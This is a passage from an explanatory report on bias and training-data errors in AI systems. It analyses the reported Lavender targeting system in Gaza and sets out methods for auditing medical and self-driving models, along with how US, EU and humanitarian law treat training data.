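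The AI Incident Database's *'Lavender'* (2024), a copy of the full investigation, lists people the software reportedly marked by mistake, including police officers, relatives of militants, men who had the same name and nickname as a militant, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned. Only some of these errors come from the training data. If a militant gives his phone to his brother, the record of who uses the phone is wrong, and even a perfectly trained model would mark the brother as a militant.

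About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the marked people by hand and judged that Lavender had marked about 90% of them correctly. If that held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people were marked wrongly. That is 0.16% of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, close to Skynet's false-alarm rate. Errors make up a much smaller share of the people marked than in the Skynet example because Gaza has far more militants per head than Pakistan has couriers.

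The 90% figure may be too high, however. Staff reportedly checked for affiliation with Hamas, which employed police officers and civil servants as well as fighters. If they defined an operative as loosely as the training team did, they would have counted some civilians as correctly marked. Sampling error matters less. With a sample of 300, it would put the number of people wrongly marked at between about 2,400 and 5,000.

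The army also changed the threshold, attacking at a lower one "in a day without targets", B. said. As an invented example, suppose 90% of the first 20,000 people marked were militants, and lowering the threshold added 17,000 more, of whom 60% were. Then only 76% of the 37,000 would be militants, and 8,800 people would be wrongly marked, compared with 3,700 if the 90% rate had held. People with lower scores should be less likely to be militants if the score means anything. B. recalled that when the army used a broader definition, Lavender "started bringing us all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers". Nobody has published the error rate at the lower thresholds.

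### Twenty seconds per target

After the sample check, the sources said, officers could adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the evidence behind each score. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm the target was a man. Hamas's military wing has no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

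Listening for a male voice doesn't show whether a man is a militant. At best, the check catches the women who were wrongly marked, so if nearly all the wrongly marked people were men, it would catch almost none of the errors. B. said he added nothing as a human "apart from being a stamp of approval". He said he trusted the software because it had proved itself, which is how automation bias usually develops. He also thought a statistical system was more trustworthy than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That is a reasonable worry about soldiers, but a model trained on labels that people chose still reflects their judgement.

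The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) also reports a 20-second review, and says Israel routinely ran its systems with confidence as low as 80% that a target was legitimate. If those confidence figures were accurate, up to one in five targets nearest the cut-off would have been wrong.

Even a perfect model would not have prevented most of the civilian deaths that the officers described. The army tended to bomb the men the software had marked at home, often at night with their families there. Two sources said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Suppose 100 strikes kill an average of two bystanders each, and 10 of the targets are misidentified. The strikes would kill 200 bystanders and those 10 men. Better training data could have saved the 10, and perhaps the families killed with them, but most of the deaths would result from the decision to bomb homes.

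### Israel's denial

In a statement to the Guardian in 2024, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied having any AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources to produce up-to-date information on members of armed groups. It said the database was not a list of confirmed militants whom the army could attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

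A public talk by one of its own officers makes the first part of this hard to accept. "Colonel Yoav", who ran Unit 8200's artificial intelligence centre, told a conference at Tel Aviv University in 2023 about a tool that could find "dangerous people" from a list of "previously incriminated people", according to Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF Unit 8200 commander reveals cyber use to target Hamas commander* gives his account of the method:

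1. Start with a group of known people.
2. Work out their close circle of contacts.
3. Calculate the relevant features.
4. Rank the results and set thresholds.
5. Use intelligence officers' feedback to improve the algorithm.

He said that such methods had helped produce 200 new targets during the 2021 war in Gaza. The tool he described may not have been Lavender, and he stressed that people made the final decisions. But whatever the army calls it, a tool that ranks people by their similarity to known militants is predicting who is a militant.

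The army and the officers may disagree less about the software than about how people used it. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) argues that their accounts can largely be reconciled. A database that combines intelligence on suspects can also contain a score. The important question is whether analysts examined each target, as the army's rules required, or approved the name in 20 seconds, as the officers described. Records of how long analysts spent on each case would help answer this, but the army has not published any.

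### Evidence since 2024

Abraham and Szor (2026), in *'NAZA'*, describe their documentary based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, mostly intelligence officers. They report that in many cases the intended target was not in the house when the army bombed it. This would be an error in operating data, because it concerns where the target was, not whether he was a militant. The film adds testimony but does not independently confirm the 2024 investigation, because Abraham also wrote that investigation and some of the interviews had already appeared in his articles.

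The army responded in October 2026. It again called Lavender an intelligence-analysis database and said AI had never selected targets independently, according to *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify* (Shapiro, 2026). It denied using fixed limits on civilian deaths. It also argued that the soldiers knew only the early stages of the process, not the later work of planners, lawyers and commanders. This is a fair point about some intelligence officers, but a weaker answer to those who say they approved the strikes themselves.

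In a legal and technical analysis of Lavender published in June 2026, Woodcock and Rehak conclude that its use violates international humanitarian law. Their technical account draws on journalism, though, and no independent researcher appears to have examined the software or its training data. There is strong public evidence that a scoring system existed and that officers relied on it, but much weaker evidence about how often it was wrong. Nobody has publicly traced a particular death to a faulty training label.

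### When the dead count as militants

A hospital that sends a sick patient home may discover its mistake when the patient comes back, but a man killed by mistake cannot show that he was a civilian. The military that killed him usually decides how to record his death, and if it records him as a militant, the mistake is counted as a correct identification.

Let q be the share of people targeted who really were militants, and m the share of the others whom the military records as militants anyway. The software's apparent success rate is then

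q + (1 − q) × m

If 70% of the targets were militants and the military records 90% of the rest as militants, the software appears to be right 97% of the time. If the military records all of the rest as militants, the software appears to be right 100% of the time, regardless of its actual accuracy.

Retraining on such records would make things worse. For example, a training list of 1,000 supposed militants might include 50 civil defence workers. If the army kills another 2,000 people whom the software marked, including 300 civil defence workers, and adds them all to the list, the share of civil defence workers rises from 5% to 11.7%. The next model will then probably give people like them higher scores. Meanwhile, militants who do not resemble anyone on the list get low scores and remain labelled as innocent in the data unless other evidence brings them to the army's attention.

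There is no public evidence that Israel has retrained Lavender on the people it killed. But Colonel Yoav said that officers' feedback improved the earlier tool, and that his unit updated its systems 150 times in 10 days in 2021. If feedback on Lavender came from officers who spent 20 seconds on each name, their approvals would have looked like confirmation that those people were militants. Skynet's analysts had a milder version of this problem when they counted it as a success that the program picked out phones the NSA was already monitoring.

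Official descriptions of the dead give some reason for concern. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, a commentary highly critical of the war, Ben Daniel (2026) says that the army's deputy chief of staff called all of the roughly 70,000 people killed in Gaza "terrorists". That cannot be literally true, because the dead include many children. But a public remark does not show how intelligence staff record individual deaths, which is what would matter for training.

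Relatives, journalists and monitoring groups sometimes prove that a man killed in a strike was a civilian. For the software to improve, someone then has to connect that finding to the score or detection that led to the strike. A US military spokesperson said it had "no way of knowing" whether particular strikes had relied on AI, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). If that is right, the people who maintain the model may never learn of even an admitted mistake.

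An army could avoid some of this by recording a dead person's status as unknown unless it had evidence that did not depend on the score. It could also have analysts who had not seen the scores investigate a random sample of marked people before any strike. Israel reportedly did such a check once, in 2023, though no one has said that the analysts were blinded to the scores. It would need to repeat the check each time it lowered the threshold.

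## How data and models are audited for bias

An audit for bias is a planned search for the people and situations that a model fails. The developer, the buyer or an independent examiner can carry it out. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) wrote a guide for hospitals, *The medical algorithmic audit*, which recommends that developers and users share the responsibility. Combined with later guidance, the procedure has seven steps:

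1. Define what the model is for and which of its mistakes does the most harm.
2. List the groups and conditions in which it might fail.
3. Record where the data came from and who labelled it.
4. Check a sample of the labels.
5. Measure the error rates for each group and condition.
6. Repeat the test somewhere that supplied no training data.
7. Keep measuring after release.

### The costly error

The error that matters most depends on how people use a model's output. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, examine three hospital uses. In one, a model predicts which patients will soon be back in hospital, so that staff can arrange home visits. Roy and colleagues recommend comparing miss rates for this use, because a false alarm wastes a visit, but a miss means a sick person goes home without help.

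For sepsis warnings, auditors compare how often the model misses cases in each group at a fixed alarm rate, since too many false alarms lead staff to ignore real ones. In intensive care, a false prediction of death can lead doctors to talk too early with a family about how far to take treatment. A model's gap between groups could therefore be acceptable in one use and unacceptable in another.

### Choosing what to compare

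*Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* describes the comparisons that makers submit to the US regulator, including those by patients' age, sex and race, by scanner and its settings, and by the type or size of the disease. It is best to list the groups to compare before seeing any results, because an auditor who tries enough groups afterwards will find a gap by chance.

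Even a good list of groups to check can leave out one that matters. Clustering can show an auditor where to look, but someone still has to examine the images and work out what went wrong. The clusters Bissoto and colleagues found in chest X-rays mostly reflected how staff had taken the image, such as from the front or the side, and only one had a significant link with an ethnic group. Pacemakers were typical of one of the clusters where the network performed worst, although the researchers knew whether the patient had a pacemaker for only 200 of about 22,000 test images. Two other clusters had similar descriptions, but the network found 39% of the enlarged hearts in one (give or take 18 points) and 15% in the other. The researchers could not explain the difference.

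### Datasheets, model cards and STANDING Together

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* that training data, which had no standard documentation, should come with a datasheet. They based the idea on the datasheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components, which give test results and recommended uses. A datasheet for a dataset records why someone made it, what it contains, how they collected the data and what it is suitable for. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) summarises further questions for data about people, including whether the dataset identifies groups, for example by race or gender, and whether the people in it knew about the collection.

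A datasheet for Project Maven's first footage would have recorded that the footage came from Somalia and that volunteers had labelled it inconsistently. Anyone planning to use the models over jungle would then have had good reason to test them there first.

In 2018, a group led by Margaret Mitchell at Google proposed model cards, which document trained models. A card lists the model's intended uses and its error rates for separate groups and for combinations of groups, such as older women.

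*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) gives more detailed guidance for health data, with 29 recommendations from an international project called STANDING Together. Eighteen are for people who build datasets. These people should report which groups are missing and why, how many patients have a trait recorded as "unknown" or "other", and whether medical practice changed while the data was being collected. They should also say who chose the labels and flag any proxy, such as healthcare costs.

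The other 11 recommendations are for developers, who should name the groups at risk before testing and report results for each group with a margin of uncertainty. They should then look for gaps in other groups and plan how to manage the risks they find. The recommendations don't endorse any method of correcting a model, because researchers are still studying whether those methods are valid.

The STANDING Together recommendations are based on agreement between experts and patients, not on evidence that datasets documented this way lead to fairer models. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed, but the number voting online fell from 194 in the first round to 71 in the third. Online voters could remove an item only if 75% opposed it, and they removed none. A meeting of 26 people later dropped three items and added one.

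*Data Fit for Health Equity* (Laws and Cockburn, 2025) reports that the British and Australian medical device regulators have acknowledged the recommendations. Laws helped write the recommendations, but she and Cockburn accept that following them in full could be expensive and that developers lack tools for doing so.

### Checking the labels

The simplest check is to ask an expert to relabel a sample, as a radiologist did with 1,200 reports from Boston. The check works better if the expert has more evidence than the first labeller, such as a biopsy result.

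*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a check that does not need an expert. The researchers train a small network to compress and reconstruct patients' records, and estimate how many examples it would need from each group. If a label picks out the same kind of patient in both groups, the two numbers should be similar.

They tried this on 1,024 patients' records, using the three labels that Obermeyer and colleagues had compared. Among the patients with the highest predicted total costs, the network would need nearly 40% more examples from one racial group than from the other. When the label was the number of chronic conditions, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The check would have raised doubts about using cost as the label before anyone built the risk score. But it can only show that one label treats the groups more evenly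 than another, so a label that was equally wrong for both groups might pass.

### How many true cases a test needs

Suppose a model misses 10% of sick patients in one group and 15% in another. An auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting that gap, which is called the power of the test, and accepts a 5% risk of reporting a gap where none exists. The number of sick patients needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

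where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% power. In this case

n = 7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 680

Large gaps are much easier to detect than small ones:

| Miss rates to tell apart | Sick patients needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 12% | About 3,800 |
| 10% and 15% | About 680 |
| 10% and 20% | About 200 |
| 10% and 30% | About 60 |

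Only sick patients count towards a miss rate. If 10% of patients have the disease, an audit needs 6,800 patients from each group to include 680 sick ones. If one group makes up 5% of a hospital's patients, the hospital would have to test about 136,000 people to reach 6,800 from that group by ordinary sampling.

That overstates the problem slightly. Such a sample would include plenty of people from outside the smaller group, so the comparison would need only about 415 sick patients from within it, but finding them would still mean testing 83,000 people. Intersections of groups require even larger samples: if women under 40 are a tenth of the smaller group, comparing them with everyone else would mean testing about 800,000 people.

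A test may be unable to detect any gap when a group is very small. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) considers a group of ten people and a model that rejects 30% of the whole population. The model would have to reject at least six of the ten for the test to detect discrimination. With a group of three and a model that rejects 40% of everyone, even rejecting all three would not be enough, because that would happen by chance 6.4% of the time.

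Audits often include subgroups that are too small to test. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compared how well two clinical models ranked patients, but only 57 of 156 subgroups were large enough for its test. The largest estimated difference between the models was in a subgroup where the uncertainty was also large.

Roy and colleagues point out that a clean audit can mean that the model has no gap, that the audit examined the wrong features, or that the group was too small. The result looks the same in each case, so an auditor should publish the number of true cases and the range of gaps that the data cannot rule out, not just "pass" or "fail".

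A pass-or-fail verdict alone can be unreliable. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) changed only the numerical settings used to run the same models, such as arithmetic precision. The verdict changed in six of the 17 cases where the sample was too small to settle whether the model met the standard, and in none of the 43 clear cases.

Some of the shortage of test data from rare groups is avoidable. Hospitals can pool their patient data, and auditors can deliberately include more people from a rare group, since a test set does not have to match the population. If there still aren't enough, the auditor should report the result for that group as unknown.

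### New hospitals and later years

A hospital considering a model can test it on its own patients. *Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers' Quality Assurance Approaches for AI* recommends collecting a representative local sample, establishing the right answers and measuring how well the model does. It also suggests adding difficult cases and deliberately degraded images.

Auditors should test a model at the threshold its developer set. *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (2022), an editorial, describes an audit in which a hip-fracture model detected a smaller share of fractures at its preset threshold. An auditor who chose a new threshold to suit the test data could miss this problem, and it would remain in the product.

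Auditors can also check whether a model has learned to recognise the hospital an image came from. *Toward universal representations of the living* recommends training a second classifier to predict the hospital, department or machine from the model's internal representation of an image. It cites a study in which networks identified the hospital system from a chest X-ray almost perfectly, and pneumonia classifiers gave inconsistent results across hospital systems. As with race, being able to predict the hospital from the representation is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the model uses this information.

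Models can also get worse after release. *Toward universal representations of the living* describes kidney-injury models that kept ranking patients well while their risk estimates became less accurate over time. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* recommends deciding before release which subgroups to monitor, including scanner types, and what to do if results deteriorate.

Setting the alarm threshold for such monitoring is difficult. In a simulation with invented patients, Roy and colleagues found that a threshold tuned on one set of patients did not work reliably on another. Evidence on small groups also accumulates slowly. A hospital that sees two true cases a week in a group would need six and a half years to collect 680. The hospital can count a missed case only if someone later finds the disease, so it has to follow up at least a sample of the patients the model cleared.

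### What makers disclose

Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, reviewed 545 studies of 252 radiology products on the market. Only 77 of them (14%) reported both the number of patients and the product's results for groups defined by sex, age or race.

| | Studies giving the number of patients in each group | Studies also giving results for those groups |
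|---|---|---|
| Sex | 366 of 453 | 59 |
| Age | 79 of 545 | 40 |
| Race or ethnicity | 45 of 545 | 8 |

The row for sex leaves out studies of organs such as the breast and prostate. Another 27 studies reported results by age but not the number of patients in each age group, so readers cannot judge how reliable those results are.

Reporting of subgroup results has not clearly improved. The odds that a study included them rose by about 4% a year, which could easily be due to chance. Manufacturer-funded studies were about as likely to include them as other studies, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial difference in either direction.

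Walston and colleagues calculate how much an overall figure can hide. If S is the share of sick patients that a product finds and x is a group's share of those patients, the lowest possible figure for the group is

S_min = 1 − (1 − S)/x

One widely studied chest X-ray product found 84% of cases on average, and women made up 47% of the patients. Given those figures, it could have found as few as 66% of the cases in women. A product that finds 86% of cases overall could miss every case in a group that makes up 14% of them. These are the worst results that the published averages allow, not estimates of actual performance.

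Other researchers could not always fill the gap by combining studies. Walston and colleagues estimate that 14 of 21 tuberculosis datasets were too small to compare the sexes, even by a lenient standard. At the usual target of finding 90% of cases, that standard requires about 139 patients of each sex with the disease.

Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, read the official product leaflets for all 20 AI radiology products that Japan's regulator had approved by the end of 2024. None of the leaflets gave results by age, sex or ethnicity. Three gave results by scanner manufacturer, and the differences could matter to a hospital. One lung-nodule detector raised 1.3 false alarms per patient on Canon scanners and 2.0 on GE scanners.

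Some of the tests were too small to split anyway. The leaflet for another nodule detector describes 36 cases, 28 of them abnormal. The review covered only the leaflets, so makers may have published more elsewhere or given more to the regulator. Kikuchi and colleagues also cite a study of 691 AI devices cleared in the United States, which found that 95.5% of the public summaries had no demographic data. When results are missing, a hospital cannot tell whether a product is biased.

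### Auditing a self-driving car

For self-driving cars, the dangerous error is failing to detect someone in time to brake. An auditor could start by listing the conditions to test. Three levels of light, four kinds of weather, four kinds of pedestrian and three distances make 144 combinations, and 680 pedestrians in each would total about 98,000. Data from ordinary driving would cover these combinations very unevenly, with many adults in daylight and hardly any wheelchair users in snow at night.

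Engineers can fill the gaps by staging or simulating scenes. In a simulator, an auditor can adapt the swap test used on language models by replaying a scene with a child in place of an adult and everything else unchanged. Moving the adult further away until both appear the same height in the image would help separate the effect of size from that of scarce training data. The auditor would still need to check the results against real images.

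When auditors test a detector on images of real streets, the correct answers, called ground truth, usually come from people who drew boxes on the same images. If an annotator and the detector both overlook a person in dark clothing, the test does not count a miss. Staged scenes avoid this problem because the testers know where everyone is standing.

Secrecy is the bigger obstacle for outsiders auditing self-driving cars. They can learn about some failures from crash reports and school-bus cameras, but only the company knows how often its cars handled the same situation safely.

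### Auditing a targeting system

*Bytes and Battles* (2024), a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, says that test data should represent the conditions in which a military will use a system, but that relevant data is hard to find or create. Maven's failures suggest that this data should cover desert, jungle, city and sea, each season, and each type of object, both intact and wrecked. It should also include civilian objects that look like military ones, such as fishing boats. The paper describes testing a model with inputs designed to fool it, which for a military would include decoys and camouflage, and retesting it after every update in case a change has made something worse.

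An army can know the correct answers for many of these tests in advance. It can park vehicles in known positions on a training range, although it may have few enemy vehicles to use. It can also count false alarms over land that it knows contains no military vehicles. A military auditor with security clearance could run these tests without publishing anything, but outsiders would then have to trust the results.

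This procedure does not work for software that labels people as militants. By the calculation above, distinguishing a 10% miss rate in one district from a 15% rate in another would take about 680 confirmed militants from each, excluding any the developers had used in training. The NSA had only seven known couriers. Investigating a random sample of people would still leave some cases uncertain, however large the sample.

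### Whether to collect race in order to test for bias

An auditor has to know each patient's race to compare miss rates by race. Alderman and colleagues argue that without such data nobody can tell who is missing from a dataset or whether a model works for them. They also accept that the data can endanger people, because in some countries a record of someone's sexual orientation could lead to prison or execution, and a rare trait can identify a patient even without a name. In such cases, they recommend publishing only totals for each group. Those totals would show who is in the dataset, but an auditor cannot calculate a group's miss rate without linking the trait to individual results.

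People also disagree about which categories to use in an audit. STANDING Together began with funding to address racial bias, but its recommendations do not specify race because the traits that matter differ between countries, and caste or tribe may be more relevant in some places. This flexibility suits an international standard, but it also makes it easier for a developer to leave out an unfavorable comparison.

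Walston and colleagues oppose pressing hospitals to collect more data on patients' traits, since patients have a right to withhold it. They suggest testing the product a second time on a benchmark dataset that includes those traits. This is a sensible way to find large gaps between groups, but a model that treats groups equally in one dataset may not do so in another, as happened with the repaired chest X-ray models.

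Software could instead guess each patient's race, but this would override the choice of patients who had withheld it, and wrong guesses would make real gaps look smaller. Suppose a model misses 20% of cases in a group that makes up 5% of patients, and 10% of cases among everyone else. If the software guesses correctly 90% of the time for both, only about a third of the patients it assigns to the small group would belong there. The measured miss rates would be about 13% and 10%, a gap of three points instead of ten. Clustering needs no demographic data, but Bissoto and colleagues' clusters mostly did not follow race, so they could not replace a direct comparison of racial groups.

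The case for recording people's race is strongest when the data is used only to test a model for bias. A hospital could ask a few thousand patients for permission to use their race this way, store it apart from their medical records and never give it to the model. Patients who agree may differ from those who refuse, but an imperfect test would still be better than none. The argument is much weaker for military targeting, because an intelligence agency that recorded people's religion or ethnicity to check its software for bias could also use those records to decide whom to watch.

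## What the law requires in hospitals, on roads and in war

The most detailed law on training data in these fields is Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act. It is not due to apply to medical devices until August 2028, applies to cars only indirectly, and does not cover purely military systems. Otherwise, officials mostly assess the finished product or investigate it after something has gone wrong.

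### The FDA's draft guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell diagnostic software as a medical device. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the company shows that its product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. The FDA's main advice on training data is in a draft guidance document, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), the draft covers what companies should put in their applications and how they should design, release and maintain the software.

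The FDA recommends that companies describe their training and test data, including how they labelled it, and explain how well it matches the patients the device is for. It also recommends that they report results by characteristics such as age, sex and race. *AI as health care*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, adds that companies should address bias early and watch for deterioration in the device's performance after release.

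Nearly two years later, the FDA does not seem to have issued a final version. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put it on the B-list, for documents the agency means to publish if it has the resources. Michelle Tarver, the head of the FDA's device centre, has said she plans to finalise it, according to MedTech Dive. AI is again among the priorities for the fiscal year that began in October, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

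Even final guidance is only advice, so a company can legally ignore it. But the FDA can refuse to clear a device if it isn't satisfied with the evidence, which gives companies a strong reason to follow the advice. MedTech Dive goes further and calls it a requirement to train on data that reflects the intended patients.

Federal regulations set binding rules on test data for some medical products. Software that sorts scans by urgency must be tested on enough cases from important subgroups to estimate its performance in each. The examples of subgroups include patients with related diseases and images taken in different ways, but not race or sex. Companies don't have to publish all these results, so the FDA may have seen subgroup figures that hospitals have not.

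The maker of a device on the market must tell the FDA if the device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, and the FDA can order a recall in the most serious cases. Reporting works better for a pump that jams than for a model that misses disease more often in one group of patients, because each miss looks like an ordinary mistake and nobody can see the pattern without comparing many patients.

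A company that finds such a gap may be able to fix it without a new application. In August 2025, the FDA issued final guidance on "predetermined change control plans" (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The company describes its planned updates in the original application, and the FDA's approval then covers them. For example, a company could plan to retrain its model on more X-rays of young women and specify the tests that the new version must pass.

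### Generative devices

The FDA's plans are less settled for devices that use generative AI, such as a chatbot that advises patients. On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not draft guidance, and the agency stresses that the paper proposes no change in policy.

MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. The consultancy Innolitics disagrees in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), citing UpDoc, a product the FDA cleared in December 2025. The disagreement may be about definitions, because UpDoc uses a language model for conversation but fixed rules for medical decisions.

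The FDA's idea is to require more evidence for riskier functions, judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Companies would test the device on up to ten kinds of ability. One is how well it performs across subgroups, which are defined by dialect, accent and literacy as well as demographic traits. Another is whether it recognises emergencies, and both missing them and sending everyone to hospital would count as failures.

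Companies would have to test the finished device, not just the general-purpose model inside it, as the law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). This matters because a company that builds a device on someone else's language model usually can't examine the training text. The FDA suggests that model developers could give it confidential files describing where their training data came from and how their models perform on different subgroups. Device makers could refer to these files but would still have to prove that their own products are safe and effective, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). The files would be voluntary, and the FDA acknowledges that developers have little incentive to disclose this information.

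The paper's most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies get devices cleared, strongly favours this. It argues that a study before release tests one version of a model on one set of patients, whereas monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted.

That is true of common failures, but monitoring is much weaker for small groups. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a year, clinicians review 1% of them, 5% of conversations involve an emergency, and 2% of patients belong to some minority. The clinicians would review

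1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 10

emergencies from that group in a year. Even detecting a miss rate of 30% against 10% takes about 60 cases in each group. The FDA could avoid this problem by requiring clinicians to review more conversations from small groups, but the company would need to know which patients belong to them.

Formal policy could be months or years away, according to Covington. Lenz (2026) writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA has in practice been reluctant to accept monitoring in place of earlier evidence, and may need new legal powers to enforce some of its ideas. A senator has released a draft bill that would give the agency new powers over AI, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. The comment period closed on 19 October, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 responses with widely differing advice.

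### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, including medical software that an outside body has to check under EU device law. Most diagnostic models fall into this category. Article 10 requires the developer's training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete".

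Several of its provisions correspond closely to the faults in the documented cases:

- Developers must state what they assume their data measures. A company that used cost as a stand-in for illness would have to write that assumption down, which would at least give an inspector something to challenge.
- They must examine the data for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights, especially where a model's outputs influence its future inputs. The feedback loop for undertested patients is an example.
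- They must look for gaps in the data and work out how to deal with them.
- They must take account of the place and setting where people will use the system, which should expose some distribution shifts before release.

Article 10 also addresses the dispute about collecting data on race. Developers may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. They must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

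The main weakness is that nobody has set a numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative". A company could reasonably argue that a dataset is representative if it matches the population, and a regulator could just as reasonably reply that it still has too few people from small groups. Technical standards are supposed to fill in such details, and their late arrival was one of the main reasons for delaying the law.

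The original start date for medical devices was 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, and negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed in May 2026 to move the date to 2 August 2028. Until then, companies need clinical evidence under the EU's existing device law, which has no comparable list of duties for training data.

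Once Article 10 applies, the private inspection bodies that already assess medical devices will check compliance. National authorities will be able to order a product off the market and fine its maker up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. However, in December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to the part of the Act that covers cars. If that becomes law, Article 10 will no longer apply directly to these devices.

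### American cars and recalls

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and they don't need federal approval before selling a new model. NHTSA, the vehicle safety regulator, investigates if problems appear. None of the federal standards specifies what data a company must use to train a self-driving system. Some states add their own controls. California, for instance, requires a permit for driverless cars and can suspend it.

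A manufacturer that discovers a safety defect has five working days to report it to NHTSA, and must then fix it free of charge. NHTSA can also order a recall, demand internal records and seek fines. A software recall can change thousands of cars within days, as with Waymo's school-bus update. But the manufacturer's report only has to describe the defect, how it was discovered and the remedy, so it can leave out the training data.

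NHTSA also requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving. Waymo's illegal passes of school buses caused no collisions, so this requirement would not have revealed them.

Some US rules test how a system performs after training. The federal rule on automatic emergency braking, issued in 2024, includes a daytime test in which a child-sized mannequin runs out from behind parked cars. A car maker that neglected children in its training data might fail. But passing a track test with one mannequin is weak evidence of safety, since even five successful runs would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. It also provides little evidence about how the car would respond to children in other clothes or postures, or in the dark.

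### European approval before sale

In Europe, a national authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. Many of the technical rules come from a United Nations forum in Geneva, and EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles. The manufacturer must show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. Officials, or technical services they appoint, audit how the company manages safety, test the vehicle, and examine its simulations. After approval, the company must report safety problems that arise on the road.

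In January 2026, the UN forum's automated-driving experts approved a draft global regulation that takes a similar approach. Neither it nor the EU regulation seems to include an equivalent of Article 10. An auditor can ask what data a pedestrian detector was trained on, but the company does not have to show that children or wheelchair users made up enough of it.

Article 10 does not apply directly to cars, because the AI Act leaves them to existing vehicle law. But the Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components. Those rules could eventually include a duty to check training data, but the Act sets no date for it.

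If an approved vehicle proves dangerous, national authorities can order a recall or withdraw the approval. The European Commission can also fine the manufacturer up to €30,000 for each vehicle that breaks the rules. The EU system is better than the American one at catching a dangerous vehicle before it reaches the road, but only if the tests cover the situation in which the vehicle fails.

Requiring companies to measure how often their systems miss children and adults could be more useful for addressing the gap between the two than a rule about the dataset. Much of the gap may come from children's small size in the image, so a company could satisfy a data rule by adding thousands of photographs of children and still have a system that misses too many of them.

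A new EU product liability law, which countries must put into effect by 9 December 2026, may make it easier for injured people to sue. It treats software as a product and covers defective medical software as well as cars, but only products that go on sale after that date. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. Such orders could give injured people access to records about training data that companies now keep private.

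### The laws of war

The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells the same model to hospitals and an army still has to follow the Act for the hospital version.

Military systems are instead subject to international humanitarian law, the body of rules on conduct in armed conflict. Four of its rules are especially relevant:

- **Distinction:** attackers may aim only at combatants, civilians who are directly taking part in the fighting, and military objects. They may not attack people who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight.
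- **Proportionality:** an attack is unlawful if the civilian harm that attackers expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- **Precautions in attack:** attackers must take constant care to spare civilians. This includes doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.
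- **Weapons review:** a state that acquires a new weapon or method of warfare must determine whether its use would be illegal. This duty comes from a 1977 treaty that the United States has not ratified, although the Pentagon reviews weapons under its own policy.

The first three rules bind every party to a conflict, whatever treaties it has signed. None of the rules mentions bias, but in 2025 the Stockholm institute SIPRI published *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, which analyses how bias could lead to violations. The analysis draws on existing literature, five interviews and a workshop in which 15 experts discussed invented cases, so it is legal reasoning and not evidence that any army has broken the law in this way.

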